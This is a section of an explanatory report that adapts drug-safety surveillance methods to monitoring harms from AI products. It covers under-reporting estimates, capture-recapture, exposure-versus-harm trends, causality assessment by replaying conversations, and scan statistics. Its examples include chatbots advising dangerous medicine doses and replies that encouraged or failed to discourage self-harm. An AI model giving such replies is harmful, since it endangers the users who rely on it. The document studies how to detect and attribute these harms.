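Sequential tests also assume that old data stay the same. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) shows how a single correction can undo a result. In its example, four patients fall ill, all within four weeks of vaccination. If the vaccine were harmless, each would have had a one in three chance of falling ill in that period rather than in the following eight weeks. The chance of all four doing so is 1.2%, low enough for a signal. If a doctor later finds that one patient fell ill after the four weeks, the chance of at least three out of four is 11%, too high for a signal.

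Model names will need corrections like this whenever a vendor's records contradict a user's guess or a fingerprint. Silva and Maro decide in advance how many records might be wrong, then set a threshold that still controls false alarms if that many are. For AI, the allowance would have to cover whole products, because correcting one vendor's model name could move hundreds of reports from one model to another at once.

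## Estimating what goes unreported and how many were exposed

The number of reports about a model depends on how much people use it (*U*), how often a use causes harm (*r*) and the share of harmful events that somebody reports (*q*). On average,

reports = *U* × *r* × *q*

Disproportionality and sequential tests can identify a model that warrants attention. To decide how urgently to act, a regulator also needs a rough estimate of *r*, which requires estimating how much harm goes unreported and how many people were exposed.

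### How many drug reactions go unreported

Researchers measure under-reporting of adverse drug reactions by searching for reactions more thoroughly than usual, for example by questioning every patient, and then checking how many of those reactions had been reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found that the median share of reactions left unreported was 94% (interquartile range 82% to 98%).

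Those percentages lead to very different estimates of the total. If 82% of reactions go unreported, about one in six reaches the regulator, so 24 reports could mean about 130 reactions. At 94%, one in 17 is reported and the total could be 400. At 98%, one in 50 is reported and the total could be 1,200.

Doctors and patients report serious reactions more often, but not in every setting. In five of the general practice studies, a median of 95% of all reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Across 19 studies that each looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

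Single studies vary even more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin blisters and peels. The country had 674 cases in six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian centre, reports were filed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. The reactions were severe in both studies, so the gap is probably due to the habits of the staff.

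Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared two counts of reactions to a glaucoma drop sold by their employer, a Mexican maker of eye medicines. The company had received 75 reports of reactions while selling about 195 million daily doses, or 0.0038 per 10,000 doses. It then followed 246 patients in Peru for 60 days, calling each three times, and learned of 94 reactions in 14,760 doses, or 64 per 10,000. By that comparison, people had reported roughly one reaction in 17,000.

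The true share is probably higher. Not everyone takes every dose a company sells, and the sales figures came from countries other than Peru. Patients called about side effects will also mention a mild sting they would never have reported, and all 94 reactions were mild. The comparison also shows which reactions people choose to report. Eye irritation made up 81% of the reactions in the follow-up and 25% of the ordinary reports. Reactions missing from the product information made up 3% of the reactions in the follow-up and 25% of the ordinary reports.

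AI users may well be selective in the same way. People expect chatbots to make things up, so they may not report a false citation, while a threat or a bizarre medical instruction will seem worth reporting. A database built from such reports would reveal strange faults better than common ones.

No one appears to have measured what share of harms from downstream AI products is reported. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates a 2009 review that found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. AI users have had no training in reporting, so complaints about consumer fraud may be a closer guide. In US surveys from 2005 to 2017, about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, according to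 *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha and colleagues).

Mengesha and colleagues also explain how so many AI cases never reach a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as in scope. If 60% of cases get through each of these six steps, fewer than 5% reach the database.

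### When under-reporting cancels out

Under-reporting on this scale does not necessarily spoil a disproportionality ratio. Let *q*<sub>a</sub>, *q*<sub>b</sub>, *q*<sub>c</sub> and *q*<sub>d</sub> be the shares of events that people report in the four cells of the two-by-two table. Then

observed ROR = true ROR × (*q*<sub>a</sub> × *q*<sub>d</sub>) / (*q*<sub>b</sub> × *q*<sub>c</sub>)

If people report 6% of everything, the shares cancel. They also cancel if M's users are readier to report every kind of harm, because *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub> rise together, or if users of every model are readier to report dangerous doses, because *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>c</sub> do. They fail to cancel when one model's users become readier to report one particular harm. Applied to the earlier table, in which model M had 24 dangerous doses among 600 reports, these changes give:

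| Change in reporting | PRR | ROR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| M's users report every harm twice as readily | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| All users report dangerous doses ten times as readily | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Only M's users report dangerous doses more readily, by a factor of three | 11.1 | 12.4 |

The PRR drops in the third row because dangerous doses are no longer a small share of the reports. This is a reason to prefer the ROR for harms that people report much more readily than others.

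Publicity tends to produce the change in the last row, since a news story usually links one brand to one harm. Suppose M is no worse than other models, with six dangerous doses in 600 reports, and half the reports, including three of the six cases, concern one famous chatbot. A newspaper then describes a poisoning, and the chatbot's users become six times as likely to report a dangerous dose. The three cases become 18, so M now has 21 dangerous doses in 615 reports, and its PRR rises from 1.0 to 3.4.

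The analyst can test for this by leaving out the famous brand. The other products on M have three cases in 300 reports, for a PRR of 1.0. A fault in the model should have raised their ratio too, so publicity is the likelier explanation. But with so few cases the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.1, so the test doesn't rule out a fault. It also works less well if the newspaper named the model, because users of the other products may then start looking for the same problem.

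Even when underreporting leaves the ratio unchanged, it delays detection. If a fault causes ten harmful events a week and people report 6% of them, the three cases that Evans and colleagues require take about five weeks to arrive. With full reporting, they would take about two days.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

An analyst with two incomplete lists of the same kind of event can estimate how many events are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what fraction of a second catch is marked.

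Suppose that vendors' logs contain 200 dangerous-dose events, public reports contain 50, and ten events are on both lists. The logs therefore caught ten of the 50 publicly reported events, or 20%. If they caught 20% of all events, the total is 200/0.2, or 1,000. This simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, so analysts often use Chapman's version, where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap:

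*N* = (*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1)(*n*<sub>2</sub> + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (201 × 51) / 11 − 1 ≈ 930

The two lists together contain 240 different events, about a quarter of the estimated total. The approximate 95% interval for the total is wide, from 480 to 1,380, because the estimate relies on only ten matches. If the analyst missed another five public reports that described events in the logs, the correct estimate would be 640.

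The calculation assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other event to be on the second. This is rarely true, because severe events are more likely to reach both lists. The table shows how a much larger total could produce the same three counts.

| | True number | In vendor logs | In public reports | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe events | 100 | 50 | 16 | 8 |
| Mild events | 2,550 | 150 | 34 | 2 |
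| All events | 2,650 | 200 | 50 | 10 |

Although the lists are independent within each row, the combined calculation gives 930, about a third of the true total. The severe events raise the overlap between the lists, which makes the logs look more complete than they are. An analyst who knew each event's severity could estimate each row separately, but the estimate for mild events would be based on only two matches.

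An entry on one list can also lead to an entry on another. A public complaint may prompt the vendor to search its records and log the event, which again makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. If a vendor instead handles complaints so well that its customers never report the problems publicly, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. But shared causes that increase the overlap, such as severity and publicity, are probably more common, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

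Two news databases would be an especially poor pair of lists. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same sources, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Their overlap would at best show how many incidents journalists covered. Matching incidents between them would also be hard, because the OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window and may list one incident several times as coverage continues. No choice of lists helps count events that can't reach any list, such as the rejection of a job applicant who never learns that AI read the application.

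### Press counts against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where press-based counts can be compared with a fuller record. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, and penalizes those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham and colleagues, compares these reports with AIID's entries on self-driving cars.

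From 2019 to early 2025, AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing a two-month lag for news coverage raised the correlation to 0.20, still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The kappa was 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. AIID had no incidents in more than half of the months, although California had at least one collision in each of those months.

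In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But AIID's average count was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in press coverage. Anyone relying on the press count could have concluded that the roads had become more dangerous after Cruise withdrew its cars.

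The two records do not cover the same events, so comparing them does not reveal what share of collisions the press missed. AIID's entries come from several jurisdictions and include cases such as complaints about Tesla's marketing, while California's reports include minor bumps. But the comparison does show that press reports are a poor substitute for a count of collisions, even for a technology that journalists follow closely. Downstream AI products get less attention, and most of the harm they do is not publicly visible.

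Abraham and colleagues also used California's mileage figures to calculate an incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the cars drove 23.4 million miles and AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat and the rate fell slightly, which the researchers took as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, explained the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate could be due to chance (*p* = 0.27), and the researchers counted miles only in California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

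Companies' reports to investors are an even weaker source. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 US filings from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the passages were generic. Companies use these filings to describe what might hurt them, mostly legal and competitive risks, so a large firm might never mention a chatbot that injured a few of its customers. The increase is therefore very weak evidence of how often AI products cause harm.

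### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to compare two periods when the data are poor. It has three steps:

1. **Ask a precise question.** The question names the subject, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event and the period, in the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [events] per [period]?"
2. **Estimate harm and exposure separately.** The analyst uses a direct count if an authoritative source has one. If not, the analyst combines partial sources, and failing that asks experts for a plausible range.
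3. **Compare the trends.** If harm grew faster than exposure, each use became more dangerous.

The third step leads to four categories. "Escalating" means that exposure and harm per use are both rising, and "receding" means that both are falling. "Mitigating" means that more people are being exposed but each use is getting safer, and "concentrating" means that fewer people are being exposed but each use is getting more dangerous.

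Their main example is the number of conversations between US users and chatbots about suicide or self-harm in which a reply encouraged it or failed to discourage it. AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When a language model estimated the number of harmful conversations behind those entries, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each covered many cases, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

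So they built an estimate from other sources:

- **Users.** ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them in the United States. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic gave 34 million US chatbot users a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
- **Relevant conversations.** OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gave 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
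- **Bad replies.** From OpenAI's tests of its own models, they estimated that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure threefold, so harm per conversation fell to about 56% of its earlier level. This counts as "mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations.

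This conclusion rests mostly on OpenAI's test results, despite the long list of sources. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad replies, so dividing harm by exposure mostly cancels out the user numbers and leaves the share of bad replies, which comes from those tests. The tests used deliberately difficult conversations and included no models older than GPT-4o, and their results may not apply to other companies' chatbots. The fall in harm per conversation therefore mainly shows that OpenAI's models improved on OpenAI's tests. The estimate also counts bad replies as harm, and nobody knows how many of those replies led to an injury.

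### When to give no answer

Mengesha and colleagues tell analysts to abstain when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, or when experts cannot agree on a range. For a trend based only on an incident database, they require at least three full matches in each period. By that rule, AIID's two matches for 2024 could not have supported a trend on their own.

Uncertainty can also prevent a classification later. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor, and a factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and double the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of possible values and counts how often each trend rises or falls, ignoring changes of less than about 5%. In the chatbot example, harm per conversation fell in about 82% of draws and rose in about 14%. The method divides the difference, a weight of 68%, among the four categories. It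 assigned 58.6% to mitigating and 9.8% to escalating, leaving 31.6% as "unclassifiable".

The table compares the chatbot example with four others, each covering two consecutive years.

| Question | Harm | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm | 2.4 million, then 4 million bad replies | 4 million, then 12 million conversations | Mitigating (58.6%) |
| Self-driving car crashes | 537, then 1,021 mandatory reports | About 57 million, then 187 million miles | Mitigating (91%) |
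| AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms | 117, then 50 at firms known to be large; 927, then 1,300 in the whole sector | Number of attempted attacks unknown | Unclassifiable |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors | A few documented cases a year | Police use extrapolated from 2020 | Unclassifiable |
| Deepfake investment scams | About 48,000, then 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, with AI's part unclear | Number of attempted scams unknown | Unclassifiable |

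The financial breaches show why abstaining can be the right choice. Most of the records did not give the firm's size. The count for large firms more than halved while the count for the whole sector rose by 40%, so an analyst could have reported either a fall or a rise by choosing which count to use.

Comparing two periods cancels out steady under-reporting. A database that records 3% of cases in both years still shows the correct trend, but if lawsuits and news coverage raise the share to 6% in the second year, the count doubles with no change in harm. This is a real possibility for reports linking chatbots to suicide, a subject that received far more press attention in 2025 than before.

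For a shared model M, an analyst could ask how many conversations each month contain a dangerous dose, among those in which people ask products built on M about a medicine. The analyst would ask the same about other models. Analysts could not currently answer this from public sources, because the figures that Mengesha and colleagues used describe chatbot brands, not the models inside other companies' products.

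### Where usage figures could come from

The first step in estimating exposure is choosing what to count. Requests are easy to count but can mislead. An AI agent might send 200 requests to finish one task, while a pharmacy chatbot sends one for each question, so measuring harm per request would make a model popular with agents look very safe. Users are a better unit for harms that build up over months. For advice to take a dangerous dose, the best denominator is the number of conversations about medicines, because that harm is unlikely in other conversations.

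Several sources hold part of the answer:

| Source | What it can supply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider or cloud host | Requests by model version and customer account | Copies that vendors run themselves; the number of people behind an account |
| Vendor | Users and topics for its own product | Every other product |
| Company announcements | Total users of a famous brand | The model and version; most smaller vendors |
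| Surveys | Which brands people use, and for what | Models, and AI that people do not know they are using |
| Web traffic | Relative popularity of chatbot websites | Models inside other companies' products |
| Downloads and ratings of open models | Interest among developers | How much anyone uses the model afterwards |

Surveys are a good way to find out what people use AI for. In a December 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information. About 72% of them had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider.

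For downloadable software, often only the measure in the last row is available. In a second case study, on deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by counting the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every two years. Developers can star a tool without running it, and one copy can serve thousands of people. A measure like this may show when a tool became widely available, but it would be a weak basis for estimating a harm rate.

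Only providers, hosts and vendors have usage figures by model and product, and they have reasons to keep them private. Competitors could estimate a vendor's sales fairly well from its monthly requests. A provider's totals would show which of its models were losing customers, and a list of its accounts would show rivals which customers to approach. Vendors that hide which model they use would also object to a table that revealed it.

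A regulator could get most of what it needs without publishing usage totals. The sequential test for over-represented groups uses each model's share of usage, so providers could send monthly totals in confidence and the regulator could release only rounded shares. It could check a provider's figure for a large vendor against the vendor's own. Vendors that run their own copies of a model would need to report that usage separately, and small vendors could report in broad ranges.

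California's mileage rule is a useful precedent because it required Waymo and Cruise, which were direct competitors, to disclose how far their cars drove. Both companies could report in miles, but AI companies would first have to agree on what counts as a conversation. California also had a list of who had to report, because it issued permits to a small number of companies, but no such list exists for downstream products.

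Rough figures can be enough for some decisions. Suppose a regulator has 24 reports of dangerous doses from model M and accepts them as genuine. It thinks people report between 2% and 18% of such events, the range implied by Hazell and Shakir's interquartile figures, and that M handled between 40 and 80 million conversations. The true rate could then be between 1.7 and 30 per million. If the regulator would restrict a model at one dangerous dose per million conversations, it can act now. If its limit is ten, it needs better data, and it should start with the reporting share, because that is uncertain by a factor of nine, while usage is uncertain by a factor of two.

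## Telling the model's fault from the product's

A regulator that has decided to act on model M's dangerous doses still has to find out what needs fixing. The cause could be the model, something a vendor added, or how people use the product, and some of the patients might have come to harm anyway.

Drug regulators call this work causality assessment. WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019) separates the question of whether a vaccine can cause a certain harm ("Can it?") from the question of whether it caused that harm in a particular patient ("Did it?"). Researchers answer the first question by studying groups of people.

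### Judging a single case

To answer "Did it?", assessors mainly look at four things:

- **Timing.** The vaccination has to come before the harm, and usually within a plausible period. In a US study of 697 people who fainted after a vaccination, 98% did so within half an hour, so someone who faints the next day probably has another reason.
- **Other causes.** In 2006, Israel halted a flu vaccination campaign after four elderly people died. Investigators found that one or two in every 10,000 people of that age would be expected to die in the week after a vaccination anyway.
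- **Withdrawal.** The harm may stop when the patient stops taking the drug.
- **Resumption.** The harm may return when the patient takes the drug again. One patient developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, three times, each within weeks of a tetanus vaccination.

Many assessors then choose one of six categories from WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs WHO's international drug monitoring. The table uses the definitions in *Normative Application of Xiyanping Injection*, a review of reactions to an injected medicine, and adds a possible equivalent for AI.

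| WHO-UMC category | Medicine | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and withdrawal (and resumption, if necessary) supports the link | The error stops when investigators replace one component and returns when they put it back |
| Probable | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improved on withdrawal | One component is the likeliest cause, but investigators had to approximate another |
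| Possible | Timing fits, but an illness or another drug could explain the event | The log shows the wrong answer, but several components could have produced it |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable | The harm began before the conversation |
| Conditional | More information is on its way | The host is still looking for its logs |
| Unassessable | There is too little information to judge | Nobody kept the input |

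Assessors often disagree about which category fits. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, had four experienced assessors judge 48 suspected reactions. For each case, two assessors used the WHO-UMC categories and the other two used a flowchart of fixed questions. The pairs using the WHO-UMC categories agreed in 34 cases (kappa 0.61), and those using the flowchart agreed in 22 (kappa 0.27). One assessor leaned towards "probable" and another towards "unlikely", whichever method they used.

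The study was small, and all four assessors worked in the same department. Still, it suggests that a detailed questionnaire about AI harms would not make experts agree. Experiments might, and they are much easier to run on AI than on patients.

### Replaying the conversation

An investigator can safely ask the same model the same question a thousand times because no patient receives the answers, whereas doctors rarely resume a drug that may have nearly killed someone.

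Take the pharmacy chatbot that told a woman to take a once-daily blood thinner twice a day. She asked once, so there is no treatment to stop and restart. Investigators can instead withdraw and resume parts of the product:

1. Send the logged input to the same model version, with the vendor's system prompt, documents, tools and filters in place.
2. Send it to the same version without the vendor's additions.
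3. Send it to an unrelated model with the additions.
4. Send it to the unrelated model without them.
5. Repeat each test many times and count the wrong answers.

If the original product makes the error in 6% of runs, the other three results suggest where it comes from.

| Likely source | Model M with additions | M alone | Other model with additions | Other model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 6% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
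| The vendor's additions | 6% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| M and the additions together | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The question, or a weakness both models share | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

An investigator needs about 210 runs of each set-up to have an 80% chance of telling a 6% error rate from a 1% rate, and about 2,300 to tell 2% from 1%. Software can check whether a dose is correct, but people need to judge whether a reply encouraged a delusion, and they should not know which set-up produced it.

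Removing the vendor's additions can also mislead. Without the pharmacy's leaflet, the model may have no dosing information and refuse to answer. A fairer test replaces the leaflet with a correct one and changes nothing else. If the error disappears, the investigator can put the old leaflet back and see whether the error returns. Changing one addition at a time shows which one causes the error, unless it takes two of them together to cause it.

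Long conversations are harder to replay on another model. If the error came in the tenth answer, investigators can give the other model the conversation up to that point, but M wrote the first nine answers, and they may lead the other model in the same direction. Investigators can also start again from the first message, but then the user's later messages respond to answers that the other model never gave.

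Replay shows which components can produce the wrong answer, and the log shows that the product did produce it, but neither shows that the answer hurt anyone. The woman might have ignored the chatbot and bled for another reason, so a doctor still has to ask when she took the extra tablets and whether she was taking another medicine that causes bleeding.

### What has to be kept

Replay depends on records that several companies hold.

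| Record | Usual holder | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including earlier messages, retrieved passages and tool results | Vendor, or a host that keeps logs | The replay asks a different question |
| Exact model version and settings, including the amount of randomness | Host | An update may hide the error |
| The model's original answer and the one the user saw | Host and vendor | A filter that changed the answer goes unnoticed |
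| Old versions of the system prompt, documents and filters | Vendor | Nobody can test the additions separately |
| A working copy of the old model | Provider | Nobody can run the replay |

Retrieved passages and tool results have to be saved as they were at the time, because a web page may have changed since, and an AI agent that can send emails must not send them again during a test. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not keep enough information to trace an incident, and that vendors may be unable to monitor all the context that users supply.

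GovAI's proposed rules on preserving data would help with the logs, but running a retired model, as the last row requires, is expensive because it takes computing power. To limit the cost, the provider could store the weights and restart the model only for investigations. If the provider has deleted the model, investigators may never be able to rate the case higher than "possible".

### Comparing vendors before and after a switch

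Replay covers one conversation at a time. Comparing groups of users can show how much harm a fault causes in practice, and it can work when nobody kept the inputs.

The simplest comparison is between vendors that use the same model. If only one of 20 vendors on model M has a product that produces dangerous doses, that product is the first place to look. If 18 do, the fault is in the model. If six do, the next step is to look for something those six share. The same reasoning applies to vaccine batches. In Melbourne in 2007, 26 of 720 girls vaccinated at one school fell ill within two hours, with dizziness, fainting and similar symptoms. According to WHO, doctors found no physical cause and nobody reported similar illness elsewhere from the same batch, so the likely explanation was a stress reaction to mass vaccination at the school.

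Vendors have different users, so a health app will give dangerous doses more often than a travel app, whichever model they use. Comparing one vendor's results before and after it changes models removes most of these differences, but something else may also have affected the results, such as a news story that made users more careful. Including a vendor that did not switch helps account for such events.

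Suppose vendor A leaves model M, while vendor B stays on it. Each has 50,000 sessions before A's switch and 50,000 after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A (leaves M) | 8 per 10,000 (40 cases) | 2 per 10,000 (10 cases) | −6 |
| Vendor B (stays on M) | 7 per 10,000 (35 cases) | 7 per 10,000 (35 cases) | 0 |

Subtracting B's change from A's, a method called difference-in-differences, gives −6 per 10,000, with a 95% interval from about −10 to −2. If B's rate had also fallen, from 7 to 4, the difference would be only −3, because half of A's improvement would have happened without the switch. With 5,000 sessions in each period instead of 50,000, the interval would run from about −20 to +8, too wide to show whether the switch helped.

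The calculation assumes that A's rate would have moved like B's if A had stayed on M. There are two common reasons why it might not have:

- **A changed something else.** A vendor that switches models usually rewrites its system prompt to suit the new one. Investigators can test this by replaying A's old inputs on M with the new prompt. If the errors disappear, the prompt may deserve the credit.
- **A switched because it had a bad month.** A product that averages five cases a month will have eight or more in about one month in seven or eight, purely by chance. If the vendor switches then, the next month will probably look better even if the new model is just as bad. Using several months of data from before the switch reduces this problem.

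A vendor can get better evidence by sending a random half of its sessions to each model for a few weeks, since the two halves will then differ only in the model. This is reasonable for minor errors, but replaying past sessions is safer when the suspected fault could put people in hospital.

A's improvement suggests that M, combined with A's product, was causing about six cases per 10,000 sessions. It doesn't prove that M also causes B's seven cases per 10,000. A shared fault would produce a rate like B's, but B could have a bad leaflet of its own. The evidence against M would be much stronger if B later stopped using M and its rate also dropped to two. It would be stronger still if a third vendor started using M and its rate rose.

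### How Eprex became more dangerous

Eprex, the anaemia drug that was hard to trace in Europe, is the best-known case of a medicine that kept its name but began to harm people after it was changed. Kidney patients who stopped making red blood cells needed almost daily blood transfusions, according to Northwestern University's *System Helps Curb Severe Anemia* (2004).

In the decade after drugs of this type came on the market, doctors linked only three such cases to them. In 1998 the maker of Eprex replaced its stabiliser, albumin, with polysorbate 80 in most countries outside the United States, because albumin comes from human blood and could in theory carry infections. Cases began to rise the same year, but the pattern emerged slowly because patients had taken the drug for an average of nine months before doctors diagnosed the condition.

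At first the maker of Eprex found nothing wrong with its manufacturing. Then an experimental chemical test showed unexpected substances from the rubber stoppers in some of the syringes. *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation* (Boven, Stryker and colleagues, 2005) compared the rates of the condition for patients who had injected different forms of Eprex under the skin.

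| Form of Eprex | Cases | Patient-years | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate 80, syringe with uncoated stopper | 182 | 530,991 | 3.43 |
| Polysorbate 80, syringe with coated stopper | 1 | 43,659 | 0.23 |
| Polysorbate 80, vial | 1 | 71,630 | 0.14 |
| Albumin, syringe or vial | 10 | 598,690 | 0.17 |

The company had used rubber stoppers since 1994 without a noticeable rise in cases. Polysorbate 80 apparently drew chemicals out of the rubber, and in mice those chemicals strengthened the immune response to an injected protein. How patients received the drug also mattered, since no case occurred in 871,098 patient-years of use when it was given only into a vein.

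The stopper explanation is probable but not certain. The rate of pure red cell aplasia with uncoated stoppers was 15 times the rate with coated ones, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 594 because there was only one case with coated stoppers. Johnson & Johnson, which sold Eprex, funded the research. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* describes a rival theory that the new formula was less stable in heat.

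The fall in cases could not establish the cause, because so much changed within a short time. The company improved storage and handling, European authorities told doctors in December 2002 to stop giving Eprex under the skin to kidney patients, and coated stoppers replaced the remaining uncoated ones in April 2003. Bennett, Luminari and colleagues found in *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy* that the rate fell by 83% worldwide after changes to how people stored, handled and gave the drug. Boven and colleagues published their comparison of stoppers about seven years after the new formula came in.

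Similarly, a vendor's system prompt may work well for a year and then start causing errors when the provider updates the model, even though the vendor has changed nothing. An investigator who asked only what the vendor had changed would miss the cause, just as nobody had reason to suspect a stopper that had been in use for four years. One company was responsible for both Eprex's formula and its syringe, but an AI product's model and system prompt usually belong to different companies, and neither may know what the other has changed.

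Pooling by active substance would not have been enough to find the Eprex problem, because it would have combined Eprex with safer brands of the same drug, epoetin alfa. Between 1998 and 2003, rates for the US brands Epogen and Procrit stayed between 0.06 and 0.2 per 10,000 patient-years, while Eprex's reached 4.5, according to *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta*. Boven and colleagues caution against exact comparisons between manufacturers, which may count cases differently. Combining data from all versions of an AI model similarly risks diluting the evidence of harm from one version with data from safe ones.

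### Testing for faults that need both parts

When a harm depends on the combination of model and product, blaming either one alone is misleading. An analyst can test for this by comparing four groups. Suppose some vendors instruct their chatbots to answer in under 50 words, and M tends to leave out "once daily" when it shortens an answer. Each group has 100,000 sessions, and the figures are dangerous doses per 10,000 sessions.

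| | Short-answer instruction | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 9 | 2 |
| Other models | 3 | 1 |

On its own, using M adds one case to the lowest rate, and the instruction adds two. If the effects were separate, M with the instruction would have 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 cases. It has 9. The other five appear only when the two come together:

excess = *R*<sub>both</sub> − *R*<sub>M only</sub> − *R*<sub>instruction only</sub> + *R*<sub>neither</sub> = 9 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 5

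The 95% interval for this excess is 2.6 to 7.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

On a multiplicative scale, the results are compatible with no interaction. M doubles the rate and the instruction triples it, so together they would be expected to produce six cases. The observed nine is 1.5 times as many, but the interval for that ratio runs from 0.6 to 3.6, which includes 1. The additive scale is more useful for a safety decision because it shows how many cases vendors would prevent by removing the combination. The analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results.

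These tests need a lot of data because the uncertainties in all four rates add up. There are also many pairs to test: 40 models and 50 common features of vendors' configurations make 2,000, so many of the flags will be false alarms. Replay can check the few that look serious by running M with and without the short-answer instruction.

### Searching every level at once

An analyst often doesn't know in advance whether a fault affects one product, one version of a model, the whole model family or everything from a provider. Testing only by product splits the cases caused by a shared model across many products, while testing only by provider mixes the cases from one faulty product or version with reports about everything else from that provider.

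A tree-based scan tests all the levels together. *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (2003) introduced the method and illustrated it by searching a tree of occupations for those linked to deaths from silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. Drug researchers more often use a tree of illnesses. Kulldorff, Dashevsky and colleagues explain that nobody knows beforehand whether a drug will harm one heart valve, all the valves or the heart in general.

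For AI, the tree would run from provider to model family to version to product. The scan works like this:

1. Count the cases and the sessions in every branch. If there are no usage figures, the analyst can use the total number of reports instead of sessions.
2. Calculate *E*, the number of cases a branch would have if all sessions were equally risky.
3. Score every branch whose rate is higher than the rate in the rest of the tree.
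4. Take the branch with the highest score as the likeliest location of the fault.
5. Have a computer scatter the same number of cases at random over all the sessions, 999 times, and record the highest score each time. If the real score beats all 999, the *p*-value is 1 in 1,000.

The score, in a rearranged form of the formula in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection*, is

*c* ln(*c*/*E*) + (*C* − *c*) ln[(*C* − *c*)/(*C* − *E*)]

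where *c* is the number of cases in the branch and *C* the number in the whole tree. Suppose there are 260 dangerous doses in a million sessions. Model family M has two versions, and five equally popular products use the second one.

| Branch | Sessions | Cases | Expected | Cases per 10,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product on version 2 | 20,000 | 16 | 5.2 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Version 2 of M | 100,000 | 80 | 26 | 8 | 42.7 |
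| All of family M | 300,000 | 120 | 78 | 4 | 15.0 |
| Everything from M's provider | 500,000 | 160 | 130 | 3.2 | 7.0 |

Version 2 has the highest score because the single product has the same rate but far fewer cases, and the larger branches include many safe sessions. If one product had caused all the extra cases, that product would have had the highest score.

Step 5 corrects for the number of branches, because each random trial also searches the whole tree for its highest score, but it doesn't correct for a news story that leads 20 users of one product to report at once. A high score still doesn't prove cause, since all five products might use the same outdated drug database.

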